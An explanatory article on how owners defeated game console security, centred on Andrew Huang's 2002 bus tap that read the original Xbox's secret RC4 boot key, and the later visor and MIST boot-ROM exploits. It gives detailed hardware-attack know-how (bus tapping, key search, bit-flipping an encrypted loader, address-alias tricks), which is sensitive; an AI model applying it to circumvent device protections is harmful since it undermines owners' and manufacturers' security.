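# How owners have extracted secrets from game consoles through buses, glitches and boot code

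## What does a game console hide from its owner, and why?

A game console is a computer made for playing games. Most of its parts resemble those of a PC, but it also contains a small amount of checking code and a few cryptographic keys that its owner can't reach. Together, these make the console reject any program the manufacturer has not approved. Owners have spent more than two decades getting past these protections. In 2002 a doctoral student read the secret boot key of Microsoft's first Xbox from the wires between two of its chips. In 2026 an attack reached the first code that the later Xbox One runs when it starts. In the years between, owners attacked one console after another through circuit boards, power supplies and programming mistakes, and manufacturers responded with new chips and new boot code.

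### The business behind the lock

Manufacturers lock consoles mainly to protect the way they earn money. When Xbox (2026), Microsoft's console business, announced a price rise in June 2026, it said that consoles typically sell "for less than they cost to make". Microsoft vice president Lori Wright testified in 2021, in the game publisher Epic's lawsuit against Apple, that "We sell the consoles at a loss", according to GeekWire's *Epic v Apple trial reveals Microsoft never made money off Xbox hardware*. Manufacturers recover the loss by taking a share of what players spend on games. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft exec*, Wright said that Microsoft needs its 30% commission to make consoles at all.

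*Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, the talk in which Huang (2002) presented his attack on the first Xbox, estimates that Microsoft lost $100 to $200 on each console, made about $7 on a game from an outside publisher, and made three to four times as much on a game of its own. If an owner buys one Microsoft game for every two from other publishers, Microsoft makes $12 to $14 a game on average and needs to sell some 14 to 17 games to recover a $200 loss. Huang's round figure was 20 games, or more than $1,000 of spending. These are an outsider's estimates, but they show why the lock has to be good enough that the typical owner still buys those games.

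Not every console sells at a loss. Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* (2021) reports a 2019 Microsoft analysis that estimated its competitors' margins, putting Sony's loss on hardware at 34% late in the life of the PlayStation 4 and Nintendo's profit on the Switch business at 6%. TechRadar's *Every price rise this generation has been a test* (2026) cites analysts who saw Sony and Microsoft growing more reluctant to subsidise hardware, though in July 2026 Notebookcheck relayed one commentator's second-hand figure of about $150 lost on each current Xbox. Nintendo still locks the Switch. A manufacturer that makes a small profit on the hardware also wants its commission on each game, and it can insist on one only while nobody else can approve software for the machine.

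*17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (Steil, 2005) lists three uses of the console that Microsoft wanted to block. Steil was a member of the Xbox Linux Project, which worked to run the free operating system Linux on the console. The first use was Linux, since a buyer who wanted only a cheap PC would take the subsidy on the console and buy no games. The second was unlicensed software, from hobbyists' own programs ("homebrew") to commercial games whose publishers paid Microsoft nothing. The third was copied games. Microsoft chose one mechanism to block all three, which was to have the console run only software that came from Microsoft and was on its original disc. This simplified the design, but it also gave three groups with little else in common a reason to attack the same mechanism.

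Huang's list of unwanted uses overlaps with this one and adds online cheating and emulation, by which he meant running a copied Xbox game on an ordinary PC. A console can keep out foreign software by recognising genuine software, but to prevent emulation it also has to stop anyone from reading its games.

### From power-on to game

Consoles enforce these rules through a chain of trust, in which each piece of boot code checks the next before running it. The first code to run is the boot ROM, which the manufacturer fixes in silicon and nobody can update. The boot ROM reads a loader from flash memory, the rewritable storage outside the processor that holds most of the console's system software. If the loader passes the check, the processor runs it, and the loader checks the system software in the same way. On some consoles the core of that software is a hypervisor, the most privileged layer,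 which controls what the operating system and games may do. The system software then checks each game.

The console stores each piece of hidden data in a different place, and most pieces have to move between chips over buses, which are sets of wires on the circuit board.

| Piece of software | Where it sits | Wires it crosses on the way to the processor |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Inside a chip, ideally the main processor | None, if it is in the processor; otherwise the bus from the chip that contains it |
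| Loader | Flash memory, in its own chip | The flash bus, and usually the memory bus |
| System software | Flash memory | The flash bus, then the memory bus |
| Game | Disc, cartridge, memory card or hard disk | The drive or card connection, then the memory bus |

Steil explains that manufacturers did not put all of a console's software in ROM because ROM costs more than flash and cannot be updated. But an owner can easily attack flash by unsoldering the chip and fitting another, connecting a second chip that overrides the first, or rewriting the contents. The Xbox, like the Nintendo 64 before it, therefore used a tiny ROM that nobody could replace to verify the contents of a large, replaceable flash chip.

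The Nintendo 3DS, a handheld console, hides its decryption keys and the part of its boot code that handles them. *Attacking the Nintendo 3DS Boot ROMs* (Scire, Mears and colleagues, 2018) describes a main chip with two kinds of processor. One runs the operating system, and a smaller security processor guards the keys and checks the boot code. At power-on, the security processor's boot ROM copies secret keys into slots that software can fill but cannot read back. It then decrypts the header of the system software in flash memory, checks that Nintendo signed it, and loads the rest. Just before handing over control, it sets a switch that makes half of the boot ROM unreadable until the next restart, so that software that later gains full control of the console still cannot read the secrets.

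*Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes how cryptography in such a design lets the manufacturer store game data on removable memory that the user handles freely, while the console still guards the data against reading, tampering and replacement. The chain is weakest at its start, because whoever controls one link controls everything after it. A flaw in a game may therefore give an attacker little, while a flaw in the boot ROM gives control of the whole machine. The manufacturer can repair a game or an operating system with an update, but not the boot ROM in consoles it has already sold.

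### Symmetric keys and signatures

The checks in the chain rest on two kinds of cryptography, and they leave very different things in the owner's hands.

A symmetric key both encrypts and decrypts. If the factory encrypts the loader with one, every console that decrypts the loader must contain the same key. An attacker who extracts the key can decrypt the loader, change it, encrypt the changed version and put it back. If the console checks only that the loader decrypts properly, it will accept the changed version, which is encrypted with the factory's key.

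A digital signature splits the work between two keys. The manufacturer first computes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone alters the software. It then transforms the hash with its signing key, a private key that never leaves the company, and ships the result along with the software. The console contains only the matching public key. In RSA, the signature scheme that both the Xbox and the 3DS use, the signature is

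$$s \equiv m^{d} \pmod{n}$$

where $m$ is the hash in a fixed, padded format and $d$ is the signing key. The console computes $s^{e} \bmod n$ from the public values $e$ and $n$, which gives back $m$, and compares it with a hash that it has just computed for itself. On the 3DS $n$ is 2,048 bits long, and nobody has a practical way of finding $d$ from $e$ and $n$. An owner who digs the public key out of the chip can check Nintendo's signatures and still cannot make one.

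This is why Huang concluded that designers in Microsoft's position should avoid symmetric ciphers and verify the flash memory with signatures. But anyone can read signed software unless the manufacturer also encrypts it, and the console must then contain a decryption key. Most of the secrets that later attackers extracted from consoles were decryption keys. Such a key lets its finder read the system software and look for mistakes in it, and may also allow games to be copied. The key alone does not let its finder approve new software if the console checks a signature at the next step.

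An attacker can also get around a signature without breaking the mathematics. One way is to modify the code that acts on the result of the check, which Huang pointed out can make the console run any software. The console therefore has to check that code too, and the code that does the checking, and so on back to the boot ROM. The other way is to find a mistake in the checking code. Steil reports that some people tried to guess Microsoft's 2,048-bit signing key by brute force, while his own group looked for software bugs and found them. On the 3DS, Scire and colleagues got the boot ROM to accept their own software as Nintendo's without learning the signing key, because of flaws in the code that reads signatures.

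### A secret in the customer's house

A key inside a console is harder to protect than one on a company's server. The company can monitor requests to its server, limit attempts, and replace the key if it suspects a leak, while an attacker sees only what the server sends back. An attacker who has bought a console can take it apart and make as many attempts as they like without being monitored. At worst, they have to buy another console. Replacing the key, as Huang noted, means paying for new chip masks (the stencils used to make a chip) and waiting for them, and the new key protects only consoles not yet made.

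The 3DS work shows how time and spare consoles help an attacker. To learn how the hidden boot code read signatures, Scire and colleagues examined many lightly used consoles and pieced together fragments of the factory's test software, which Nintendo had erased but not overwritten. They then searched for signatures that would exploit the flaw, and about one attempt in 8 trillion succeeded. A remote server checking each attempt would have cut them off long before they finished, but they could run the search themselves. Using graphics cards in a few desktop machines, plus two rented cloud servers, they found all six signatures they wanted in about nine days.

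If every console of a model contains the same secret key, the first person to extract it can publish it for everyone else. The Xbox had such a key, and Huang listed this among the reasons its security was fragile. Steil observed that hobbyists borrow equipment from employers and universities, and that a manufacturer can't rely on an attack being too expensive because somebody will be able to afford it.

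### Ways in, and the edge of the chip

Attackers with physical access to a console can read the signals on a bus by attaching a tap, a connection that copies the signals without changing them. They can then record any data sent unencrypted, including keys. To change the signals, they need an interposer, a device placed in the signals' path that can both read and change them. With one, an attacker can feed the processor instructions that the flash memory never contained.

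Glitching a chip means briefly disturbing its voltage, clock, reset or another signal line so that it executes an instruction wrongly but keeps running. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) describes how several researchers used a voltage glitch to make the type of chip inside the Nintendo Switch skip the instruction that locks its boot ROM against reading. A side channel is information that leaks from a chip through its power use, timing or radiation rather than its normal output. For example, if a check compares a secret value with a guess byte by byte and stops at the first mismatch, the time it takes reveals how much of the guess was right.

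An attacker can open a chip by removing its package, then read or alter the silicon directly with microscopic probes or a focused ion beam. The attacker no longer depends on what the chip sends to its pins.

Writers on hardware security disagree about whether glitching and side-channel attacks are chip-level or board-level. *Analyzing the Attack Surface and Threats of Industrial Internet of Things Devices* (2024) classes them as attacks on chips because the chip is the target. *SoK*, a survey by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, classes them as board-level because they work on the board's wires and parts and leave the silicon untouched. Under this definition, only attacks that read or alter the silicon itself are chip-level. This definition is more useful here because it separates attacks by cost.

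Attacking a chip costs more than attacking a circuit board largely because the chip's features are smaller. According to Harrison and colleagues, the features an attacker must reach on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. The Xbox chip containing the secret boot code had features of about 0.15 micrometres, under six or seven layers of metal. A copper track a tenth of a millimetre wide, common on circuit boards, is nearly 700 times as wide, and a patient person with a soldering iron and a microscope can attach a wire to it. Work on the silicon requires probing stations and ion-beam machines, which cost far more to buy and run.

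Besides the difference in size, a chip is harder to attack than a board because it is harder to know where to look. A board has tens to thousands of components, and many of the signals between them follow published standards. A chip may contain more than a billion transistors, and working out which few of them matter can take far longer than reaching them. Many designers therefore let no unencrypted secret leave the chip, so that an attacker with access to the board still has to get inside the chip.

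Harrison and colleagues cite Tony Chen of Microsoft, who said that in planning the Xbox One the company assumed that every exposed pin on the board was open to attack but did not consider chip-level attacks, because opening a chip costs more than several video games. That comparison works if each owner has to open their own chip, but not if one laboratory can open a single chip and find a key that works in every console.

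## How was the original Xbox's boot key read from a bus?

Microsoft released the Xbox in November 2001. Within about a week, Andrew Huang, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked out how to replace its flash chip with a socket, so that he could remove the chip, read it and put in a changed one. He kept a diary of the work, *bunnie's adventures hacking the Xbox*, under his nickname, bunnie.

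The chip contained four identical copies of a 256-kilobyte image. Ordinary file compression barely shrank the chip's contents, from 1,024 kilobytes to 1,004. Program code usually compresses well, so Huang concluded that most of the image was encrypted, compressed or both. A second console yielded the same image, which suggested that Microsoft had not encrypted the software differently for each Xbox.

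Only the last 512 bytes looked like ordinary code. A PC processor of this type starts executing 16 bytes below the top of its address range, and on most PCs that address leads to the end of the flash chip, where this code was. The code set up the machine and then ran a decryption routine that resembled RC4, a common cipher of the time. Huang rewrote the routine and ran it over the image, but the output was meaningless. For a while he and a collaborator suspected that Microsoft had swapped some of the wires between the chips, so that the processor received the data in a different order from the one he had read.

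Huang then overwrote all 512 bytes of the code, in each of the four copies, with instructions that do nothing. The console still started normally, so the processor could not have been running that code. Some other chip had to be supplying its first instructions, and Huang settled on the southbridge, which links the processor to slower parts such as storage and controllers. Similar experiments showed that the hidden code occupied the top 512 bytes of the address range, covering whatever the flash chip had there.

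### Decoy or leftover?

In the memo that MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published in May 2002, Huang called the false boot code a decoy, designed to defeat anyone who did what he had just done. Steil thinks it got there by accident. He says the code was a very old version of the secret boot ROM that Microsoft's build tools linked into the flash image, and that nobody noticed before the consoles shipped.

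Steil gives no source for this, but the details fit his account better. The false code goes through the same steps as the real code, and the last 16 bytes of the two are identical. It also contains an interpreter for a table of commands stored elsewhere in flash, and the table includes commands that this interpreter doesn't recognise, as one would expect if Microsoft had gone on developing the table after it abandoned the code. Huang had taken the cipher in the false code for a modified RC4, but Steil identifies it as RC5, which he believes Microsoft dropped in favour of RC4. A designer who wanted a decoy also had little reason to copy the layout of the real code, and Huang later used the false code as a template when he pieced the real code together. If Steil is right, leaving in the current version by the same mistake would have put the key in the flash chip, where Huang could have read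 it in the first week.

### What the 512 bytes do

The secret boot ROM sits in the southbridge, but the main processor runs it. In order, the code

1. switches the processor to 32-bit mode and sets up its memory addressing;
2. runs an interpreter, which reads a table of simple commands from flash and carries them out to set up the other chips and the main memory;
3. turns on the processor's caches, the small, fast memories inside the processor itself;
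4. decrypts the loader from flash into main memory, using RC4 and a 128-bit key;
5. compares a 32-bit value near the end of the decrypted loader with a constant;
6. jumps to the loader if the two match, and otherwise hides the boot ROM and tries to halt the machine.

The loader, about 24 kilobytes long, then hides the boot ROM from the processor so that no later code can read it. It decrypts the system software with another key, stored in the loader, then decompresses, checks and starts it.

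These steps are awkward because ROM inside a multi-purpose chip is expensive and Microsoft allowed itself only 512 bytes. Steil breaks down how they were used in an earlier article, *The Hidden Boot Code of the Xbox*. Setting up the processor takes about 145 bytes, the interpreter about 175, and the decryption routine with its key about 150. That leaves about 40 bytes for checking the loader and handling a failure.

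The interpreter also saves space. Full instructions for starting the chips and memory would have needed more than 1,000 bytes, partly because Microsoft had bought cheap memory chips of uneven quality, so each console has to test how fast its own memory can run. Microsoft therefore kept the instructions as an unencrypted table in flash and put only the interpreter in the ROM.

Forty bytes was too little space for a hash of the loader, so the designers had the console check a single 32-bit value instead. Huang pointed out that this check only detects a failed decryption, so anyone who had the key and the expected value could make the console accept their own loader. The whole chain of trust therefore depended on keeping the 16-byte key secret.

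### Why the designers trusted a fast bus

The 16-byte key would have been safest inside the processor, where it would never have crossed a wire on the board. But Microsoft was buying a standard Intel processor at a low price, and adding a private ROM would have required a custom version. Nvidia already made the southbridge specially for the Xbox, so adding a small ROM to it was practical.

Because of this choice, the boot code has to cross two buses to reach the processor. It goes from the southbridge over a bus called HyperTransport to the northbridge, the chip that connects the processor, main memory and graphics, and then over the processor's own bus. The code must be unencrypted on both buses because a standard processor contains no key to decrypt its first instructions.

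To hide the key from anyone listening to the memory bus, Microsoft's engineers wrote the boot code to load it straight into the processor's cache and never into main memory. They relied on HyperTransport's speed to protect the key on that bus. Steil reports that a former Microsoft employee confirmed this reasoning, saying the developers thought nobody could listen in on HyperTransport.

### Five routes to the hidden code

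Huang considered five ways of getting at the 512 bytes. The most direct was to open the southbridge and read the ROM from the silicon. He and his girlfriend dissolved the packaging of three of the Xbox's chips and found that, as he had feared, broad metal power lines covered the southbridge and hid what lay beneath. Reading the ROM would have meant stripping the chip layer by layer and photographing it with an electron microscope. Chipworks, a company that did such work, would have charged about $10,000, and Huang also expected copyright trouble. A student could not pay that, but a business hoping to sell modchips might have paid it to get the secret without tapping a bus.

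Huang also considered the processor's debug port, which follows the JTAG standard and lets engineers stop a processor, step through its instructions and inspect memory. Microsoft had permanently disabled the port by connecting its reset pin to ground underneath the processor. To free the pin, Huang would have had to remove the processor and fit a socket, at an estimated cost of hundreds to thousands of dollars. He would then have had to work out Intel's debugging commands, which were largely unpublished.

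In *JTAG Hacking the Original Xbox 2023* (2023), a researcher at the security company RET2 describes making a small circuit board that fits between the processor and the motherboard. It passes most of the processor's signals straight through and brings the debug signals out to a connector. Five boards cost $20, plus $20 for shipping, and the connector cost $15.

The first attempts failed because another chip on the motherboard resets the Xbox unless the processor responds correctly to a test within about 200 milliseconds of starting, which a processor stopped by a debugger cannot do. A cheap hobbyist microcontroller supplied the responses instead. The debugger then stopped the processor at its first instruction, and the researcher read all 512 bytes.

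Huang's decision still looks right for 2002. The debugger that made the difference was a professional tool from the Xbox's era, and such tools had sold for $9,000 to more than $40,000. By 2023 they rarely came up for sale, but they went for $25 to $75 when they did.

The other three routes were taps on buses, and Huang compared them mainly by the number of wires he would have to solder.

| Bus | Signals to tap | Data rate | Huang's objection |
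|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 128 data lines, plus address and control lines | 6,400 MB/s | Too many lines, and the key might never cross this bus |
| Processor to northbridge | 64 data lines, plus about 50 address and control lines | About 1,060 MB/s | Too many lines, and hard to tap without disturbing the signals |
| HyperTransport, northbridge to southbridge | 8 data lines, a clock and a strobe in each direction | 400 MB/s each way | Fast for its few lines |

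The data rates for the two wide buses follow from their widths and clock speeds. The bus that Microsoft trusted for its speed had the lowest data rate of the three. Each of its data lines switched as fast as a line of the memory bus, but it had so few lines that its data rate in each direction was a sixteenth of the memory bus's.

Tapping the memory bus would have required four adapters at about $600 each, not counting recording equipment, and might have recorded everything except the key. Tapping the processor bus would have required either a special socket costing many thousands of dollars or about a hundred probe wires soldered on by hand. Each wire raised the chance of a short circuit or a torn track that would ruin the board.

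HyperTransport had ten signals in each direction, and Huang needed only the ten leaving the southbridge. The tracks ran side by side, evenly spaced, across the open surface of the motherboard. The bus specification was public, and Microsoft or its manufacturer had printed labels beside the clock and strobe lines, perhaps to help with factory testing.

The bus was also slower than Huang had feared. He had expected a 400 MHz clock, based on Nvidia's advertised rate of 800 megabytes a second, but he measured 200 MHz with an oscilloscope. The advertised rate was the total for both directions.

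He could have bought a HyperTransport analyser, but the one he found cost more than $25,000, without the high-end recording instrument that it plugged into. As Huang, in *Hacking the Xbox*, his 2003 book on the console, adds, it also worked only on circuit boards that someone had designed to accept it. He decided in late January 2002 to build his own and had a working tap in late February. (Steil's earlier article puts the extraction at Christmas 2001, which Huang's own dates rule out.)

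### Building the tap

A wire that branches off a fast bus to tap it has to be very short. At these speeds a signal behaves like a wave travelling along the bus wires, and a long branch sends back reflections that can corrupt the data for both the chips and the eavesdropper.

Huang designed a small circuit board with a row of bare copper tracks running up to one edge, spaced to match the HyperTransport tracks on the motherboard. To find the spacing, he measured the width of the whole bus with a caliper and divided it by the number of tracks and gaps. He then printed his layout on paper at full size and compared it with the motherboard. A commercial board maker delivered two copies in five days at $33 each. He shaped the edge on a belt sander so that the board would stand at an angle, leaving room for a soldering iron.

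Next he sanded the protective coating off the motherboard's tracks, lined up his tap board under a microscope, fixed it in place with hard epoxy and soldered each pair of tracks together. The epoxy was strong enough that he could lift the whole Xbox by the tap board. This work took patience and a steady hand, but no equipment beyond a decent electronics bench.

HyperTransport sends each signal over two wires. One carries the signal current and the other carries the return current, and the receiver reads the voltage difference between them, which makes the signal more robust at high speed. Few recording instruments of the time could accept signals in this form, but Huang noticed that HyperTransport was closely related to LVDS, a signalling standard common in flat-panel displays and telephone equipment. An LVDS receiver can read a voltage difference as small as about 0.1 volts, and HyperTransport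 normally produces 0.6. A cheap LVDS converter chip, mounted on the tap close to the motherboard, could therefore turn the ten tapped pairs into ten ordinary signals.

### Slowing the data down

He recorded the data with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. He already had one on a board he had built for his doctoral thesis, a prototype network router for a supercomputer. According to its data sheet, the FPGA was too slow for the job.

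The bus moves 8 bits at a time and uses both the rising and the falling edge of a 200 MHz clock, so it carries data 400 million times a second:

$$8 \text{ bits} \times 200 \text{ MHz} \times 2 = 3{,}200 \text{ Mbit/s} = 400 \text{ MB/s}$$

Huang configured the FPGA to deal the incoming bytes out in turn to four sets of storage cells, then read all four sets together. The stream that came out was four times as wide and four times as slow:

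$$32 \text{ bits} \times 100 \text{ MHz} = 3{,}200 \text{ Mbit/s} = 400 \text{ MB/s}$$

No data is lost, and only the first few storage cells have to work at full speed. Huang placed those cells by hand inside the chip and adjusted their delays one by one until the recording matched what an oscilloscope showed on the bus. The manufacturer's software could lay out the rest. He also relied on the safety margin that chip makers build into their published speed limits.

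The FPGA's memory could store only a short stretch of the recording, so Huang had the FPGA discard the zeros that fill the bus when it is idle. He also restarted the console many times, beginning each recording a little later, and joined the pieces. The pieces fit together because the console's startup sequence is the same every time.

### Making sense of the recording

At this point Huang had a stream of bits but did not know which wire carried which bit, or which wires were reversed. The reversed wires were easy to find because an idle bus should read as all zeros. Any wire that showed a one while idle was reversed.

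Eight data lines can be ordered in 40,320 ways ($8!$). Huang narrowed these down using the number of ones in each byte, which stays the same however the bits are reordered. Much of the traffic had to be data from the flash chip, whose contents he already knew, so he counted the ones in each recorded byte and looked for the same sequence of counts in the flash image. This identified stretches of the recording that corresponded to known data. A short program then swapped columns of bits until every value matched.

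The recording still made no sense, because it contained encrypted data and scraps of code but nothing that looked like the start of a program. The console resets the HyperTransport bus at power-on and again after it processes the command table. Huang had assumed that only the first reset happened, and his recorder cleared itself at each reset, so it kept only what came after the last one. Once he set it to trigger on the first reset, the processor's first instruction was easy to spot.

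Then he had to separate the hidden code from the flash data travelling over the same wires. He searched his copy of the flash image for the first 32-bit word of each burst. If the word wasn't there, the burst probably came from the secret boot ROM.

The processor's caches are off for about the first 24 million bus cycles, and it fetches the interpreter's instructions repeatedly, so Huang skipped that part. After the boot code turns the caches on, the instructions arrive in blocks of 16 or 32 bytes. The tap recorded data without addresses, so Huang had to work out where each block belonged in the 512 bytes. He did this by following the program's jumps from one block to the next, using the false boot code from the flash chip as a guide to the layout.

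### Finding the key

The reassembled code showed that the Xbox decrypted its loader with RC4 and a 128-bit key. RC4 is a stream cipher. It stretches the key into a long sequence of pseudorandom bytes and combines each one with a byte of the encrypted data:

$$p_i = c_i \oplus k_i$$

Here $c_i$ is an encrypted byte, $k_i$ is the corresponding byte of the sequence, $p_i$ is the decrypted byte, and $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

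Huang had the cipher and the encrypted loader but wasn't sure which of the recorded bytes were the key, so he used a program to try them all. It decrypted the loader using 16 consecutive bytes of the recording as the key, then moved along by one byte and tried again. For each attempt, it counted how often each byte value appeared in the output.

Huang identified the right key by counting how often each byte value appeared in the decrypted output. A wrong key produces output that looks random, with each of the 256 possible values appearing about equally often, or roughly 96 times in 24 kilobytes. In real program code, some values, such as zero, are far more common than others, so uneven counts showed that the key was right.

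In a block of 512 bytes a 16-byte window can start in only

$$512 - 16 + 1 = 497$$

places. Decrypting the whole loader at every one of them comes to about 12 megabytes of work, a trivial job for a desktop computer even then. The recording held more than the boot ROM alone, but a few thousand extra windows would have made no practical difference.

An attacker without the tap would have had to search $2^{128}$ possible keys, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Huang compared this with distributed.net, a public project that had spent more than four years on a 64-bit key and was then testing over 100 billion keys a second. At that speed, testing every 128-bit key would take about $10^{20}$ years. The cipher's strength did not matter to anyone with a tap, who could record a few hundred bytes known to contain the key.

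With the key, the cipher and the constant, Huang could write a loader that the Xbox would accept. Others soon found ways past the boot code that did not require tapping the bus, and Microsoft revised the southbridge later in 2002.

### Three weeks and fifty dollars

Huang put the cost at about $50 a board and said the work took three weeks of his spare time, including five days waiting for the board maker. A commercial analyser would have cost at least 500 times as much.

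The $50 figure leaves out the recorder, which Huang already owned from his thesis work, and Steil notes that he could also use the MIT hardware lab. But the parts were not expensive. A newer FPGA that suited the job better cost about $50, and in the slides for his conference talk that August, Huang estimated $50 to $100 for a redesigned tap with the FPGA on the same board. The skill to run an FPGA faster than its specification and to read processor instructions out of a stream of numbers was scarcer than the parts. Microsoft's engineers had judged the bus's security by the price of equipment to tap it. Huang attributed their error to two recent changes. Companies would now make a one-off circuit board cheaply within days, and programmable chips had become fast enough to follow the bus.

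### What Huang would have changed

Huang explained why a manufacturer in 2002 would hesitate to encrypt the bus, which was the obvious fix. Encryption would delay every transfer, slowing the whole machine, and it would use more power. A chip uses power on a bus mostly when the signals change, and Huang had seen this bus busy well under 10% of the time. Good encryption has to make an idle bus look the same as a busy one, so the signals would change almost constantly and the power needed to drive them would rise more than tenfold.

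He also worried about reliability. A single wrong bit on an unencrypted bus spoils one value, or nothing if the bus is idle, but on an encrypted bus it can garble a large block of data. With a stream cipher, the damage continues until the two ends resynchronize.

Encrypting HyperTransport alone would also have left the processor bus exposed. Tapping that bus would have meant soldering about a hundred wires instead of Huang's twenty, which is harder but not impossible.

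He recommended that designers trust no bus in the machine and have the boot ROM check a digital signature on the loader. A tap could then record only the public key. He also suggested a system that never reveals the whole signing key to any employee, so that nobody could leak it.

Checking signatures in the ROM would probably have required a larger ROM, because the public-key algorithm, its key and the start-up code had to fit into 512 bytes, and a 2,048-bit public key takes up 256 of them. Steil describes a design that needs less space. The ROM stores only the hash of a small loader that never changes, and the loader, which can be as long as necessary, checks the signature on everything else. The ROM then needs a hash function that fits into the few dozen spare bytes.

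Signatures would not have kept the system software private, since a tap could still record it after decryption. Huang also thought that an attacker might alter the software in main memory after the console had checked it, as some modchips were rumoured to do on Sony's PlayStation 2. Periodically rechecking the most important code while the console runs would make that harder.

Some of his advice was more mundane, such as spraying a coating over the test points on the back of the Xbox motherboard. The factory used these points, which connected to every pin of the flash chip, to find faults. An owner could press a bed of spring-loaded pins against them and rewrite the flash without soldering. The coating would have made the points much harder to misuse, but it would also have made broken consoles harder to repair.

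## Did the Xbox depend on that one key, and did Microsoft's repair hold?

Anyone with the key Huang recovered could replace the system software of any Xbox. But people who read the recovered boot code soon found mistakes that let them take over the console without the key. Microsoft revised the southbridge in the summer of 2002, and the Xbox Linux Project read the new boot ROM about two weeks after the revised consoles appeared.

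### Why the key gave full control

The secret boot ROM decrypted the loader with RC4 and then compared one 32-bit value near the end with a constant. Steil says Microsoft's engineers meant this comparison to work as a hash of the whole loader. That can work with a cipher that feeds the decrypted data back into its key stream, because a change anywhere before the checked value then garbles everything after it, including that value. RC4's key stream depends only on the key, so changing one encrypted byte changes only the matching decrypted byte.

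A made-up three-byte loader shows the effect. Its bytes are written in hexadecimal, from 00 to FF, and the last one is the check value. On the Xbox's processor, 74 means "jump only if a comparison came out equal" and EB means "always jump".

| | Instruction | Jump distance | Check value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original loader | 74 | 05 | 5A |
| Key stream | A1 | 3C | 7E |
| Encrypted loader in flash | D5 | 39 | 24 |
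| Encrypted loader after the attacker's change | 4A | 39 | 24 |
| What the console decrypts | EB | 05 | 5A |

The attacker wants to replace 74 with EB. Since $74 \oplus EB = 9F$, the attacker combines the encrypted byte, D5, with 9F to get 4A. The check value still decrypts to 5A, so the console accepts a loader that now always jumps. With a simple form of feedback, in which each decrypted byte is also combined with the one before it, the difference of 9F would carry through to the check value at the end. It would decrypt to C5, and the console would reject the loader.

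Feedback would not have stopped someone who had the key, though, since they could still encrypt a new loader. RC4 made it easier to change a few bytes and leave the rest alone. Steil reports that some early modchips did this, passing most reads through to the original flash chip. The mistake was easy to make, and Huang's slides from August 2002 also wrongly state that a change to the encrypted loader corrupts everything after it.

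Once attackers controlled the loader, they had it decrypt the system software and then patch it. The patched software ran programs without a valid Microsoft signature and games from recordable discs.

### The factory port

The first modchips needed 31 wires, soldered in parallel with the flash chip. Modchip makers then found a slow connection, called the LPC bus, that Microsoft had included for its own factory. The factory soldered an empty flash chip to each motherboard and attached an external ROM to the LPC bus. The console started from the external ROM, which programmed the flash chip. Steil says this was much cheaper than programming the flash chips beforehand.

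Every Xbox sold to the public still looked for a ROM on the LPC bus if its flash chip seemed to be empty. A modchip could make the flash look empty by grounding one of its data lines, then supply its own software over that bus. Connecting the modchip took nine wires, but some companies replaced the solder with spring-loaded pins, so an owner could fit the chip in minutes.

Microsoft removed some of the LPC pins from later motherboards but could not remove the bus while the factory needed it. From May 2004 it put the system software in true ROM, inside the same package as the video encoder, and the factory no longer needed the bus. But the southbridge still checked for an external ROM, because Microsoft had not paid for another revision of that chip. Modchips therefore still worked, though they were harder to install.

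### Two attacks that needed no key

The Xbox Linux Project wanted to publish replacement system software along with its source code. Software that used the ordinary boot process would have had to include Microsoft's key, and Steil says some jurisdictions treated including it as illegal. The developers therefore searched the 512 bytes of boot code for mistakes.

The obvious place to look was the command table, which the boot ROM read from flash to set up the chips and memory. Microsoft had neither encrypted nor checked the table, so anyone could add commands. Its engineers had expected this and made the interpreter block reads from the boot ROM's addresses, which worked. They also made it block the command that hid the boot ROM, and made the code for a failed check hide the ROM before halting the processor, but both of these precautions failed.

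When a check failed, the boot code had to both hide the ROM and halt the processor. If it halted the processor first, it could not then hide the ROM, and someone could attach a device to the idle southbridge and read the code. If it hid the ROM first, the halt instruction would disappear too, and the processor would run whatever was at the same address in flash. Microsoft's engineers therefore put the hiding instruction at the very top of the address range. The processor would have no next address to go to, and they expected the resulting error to halt it.

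A hacker known as visor wondered whether the processor really halted. On the Xbox's Intel processor, the address after the highest one wraps round to zero, which is in main memory. He added commands to the table to write a jump instruction at address zero, then corrupted the loader so that the check would fail. The processor ran past the top of the address range, continued from zero and followed the jump to his own code in flash.

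AMD's processors do halt at this point, and the first development systems used them. Microsoft switched to Intel after Intel offered its chips for less money. Steil traces Intel's behaviour to the 1970s, when some computers had their ROM at the bottom of memory and the processor had to run up through empty addresses to reach it. He concludes that Microsoft did not retest its security code on the Intel processor or read Intel's documentation.

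The second attack, called MIST, got past the block on hiding the boot ROM. The interpreter compared the address in each command with the one address that controls the ROM, and it blocked the command if they matched exactly. But seven bits of that address have no function, and the southbridge ignores them. The same control therefore answers to

$$2^7 = 128$$

addresses, and the interpreter recognised one of them. A command sent to any of the other 127, an alias, hid the ROM while the processor was still running code from it. The processor then fetched its next instructions from the flash underneath. An attacker could fill that area with instructions that do nothing, followed by a jump, so the exact landing point didn't matter. Steil's group also found that a different command could send the forbidden address one byte at a time, which the interpreter did not check at all. They kept this to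 themselves until 2005 in case Microsoft fixed MIST.

Hackers devised the visor and MIST attacks, and discovered that the RC4 check was empty, by reading the boot code that the tap had recovered. Steil says that they found the three bugs within days of first looking at the code. Someone might have found the wrap-around earlier, because the outdated boot code that Microsoft left in the flash chip also contained a version of the routine for a failed check. But nobody is known to have exploited it before the tap.

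### The repair

Microsoft started making revised consoles, which hackers called version 1.1, in August 2002. It scrapped thousands of southbridge chips. Steil's slides quote a company, apparently Nvidia, announcing "an inventory write off in Q2" for Xbox chips made obsolete "by way of the MIT hacker".

The new boot ROM had a new key and a real hash. *Use of hashing in a secure boot loader* (Benaloh, Chen and colleagues, 2005), Microsoft's patent on the new process, describes boot code that hashes a short preloader and compares the result with a value stored beside the code. The preloader then checks the remaining software against a digital signature. This is close to the space-saving design that Steil recommends. According to xboxdevwiki's *MCPX ROM*, a page by hobbyists who document the console, the revised Xbox did hash a small loader and run it directly from flash.

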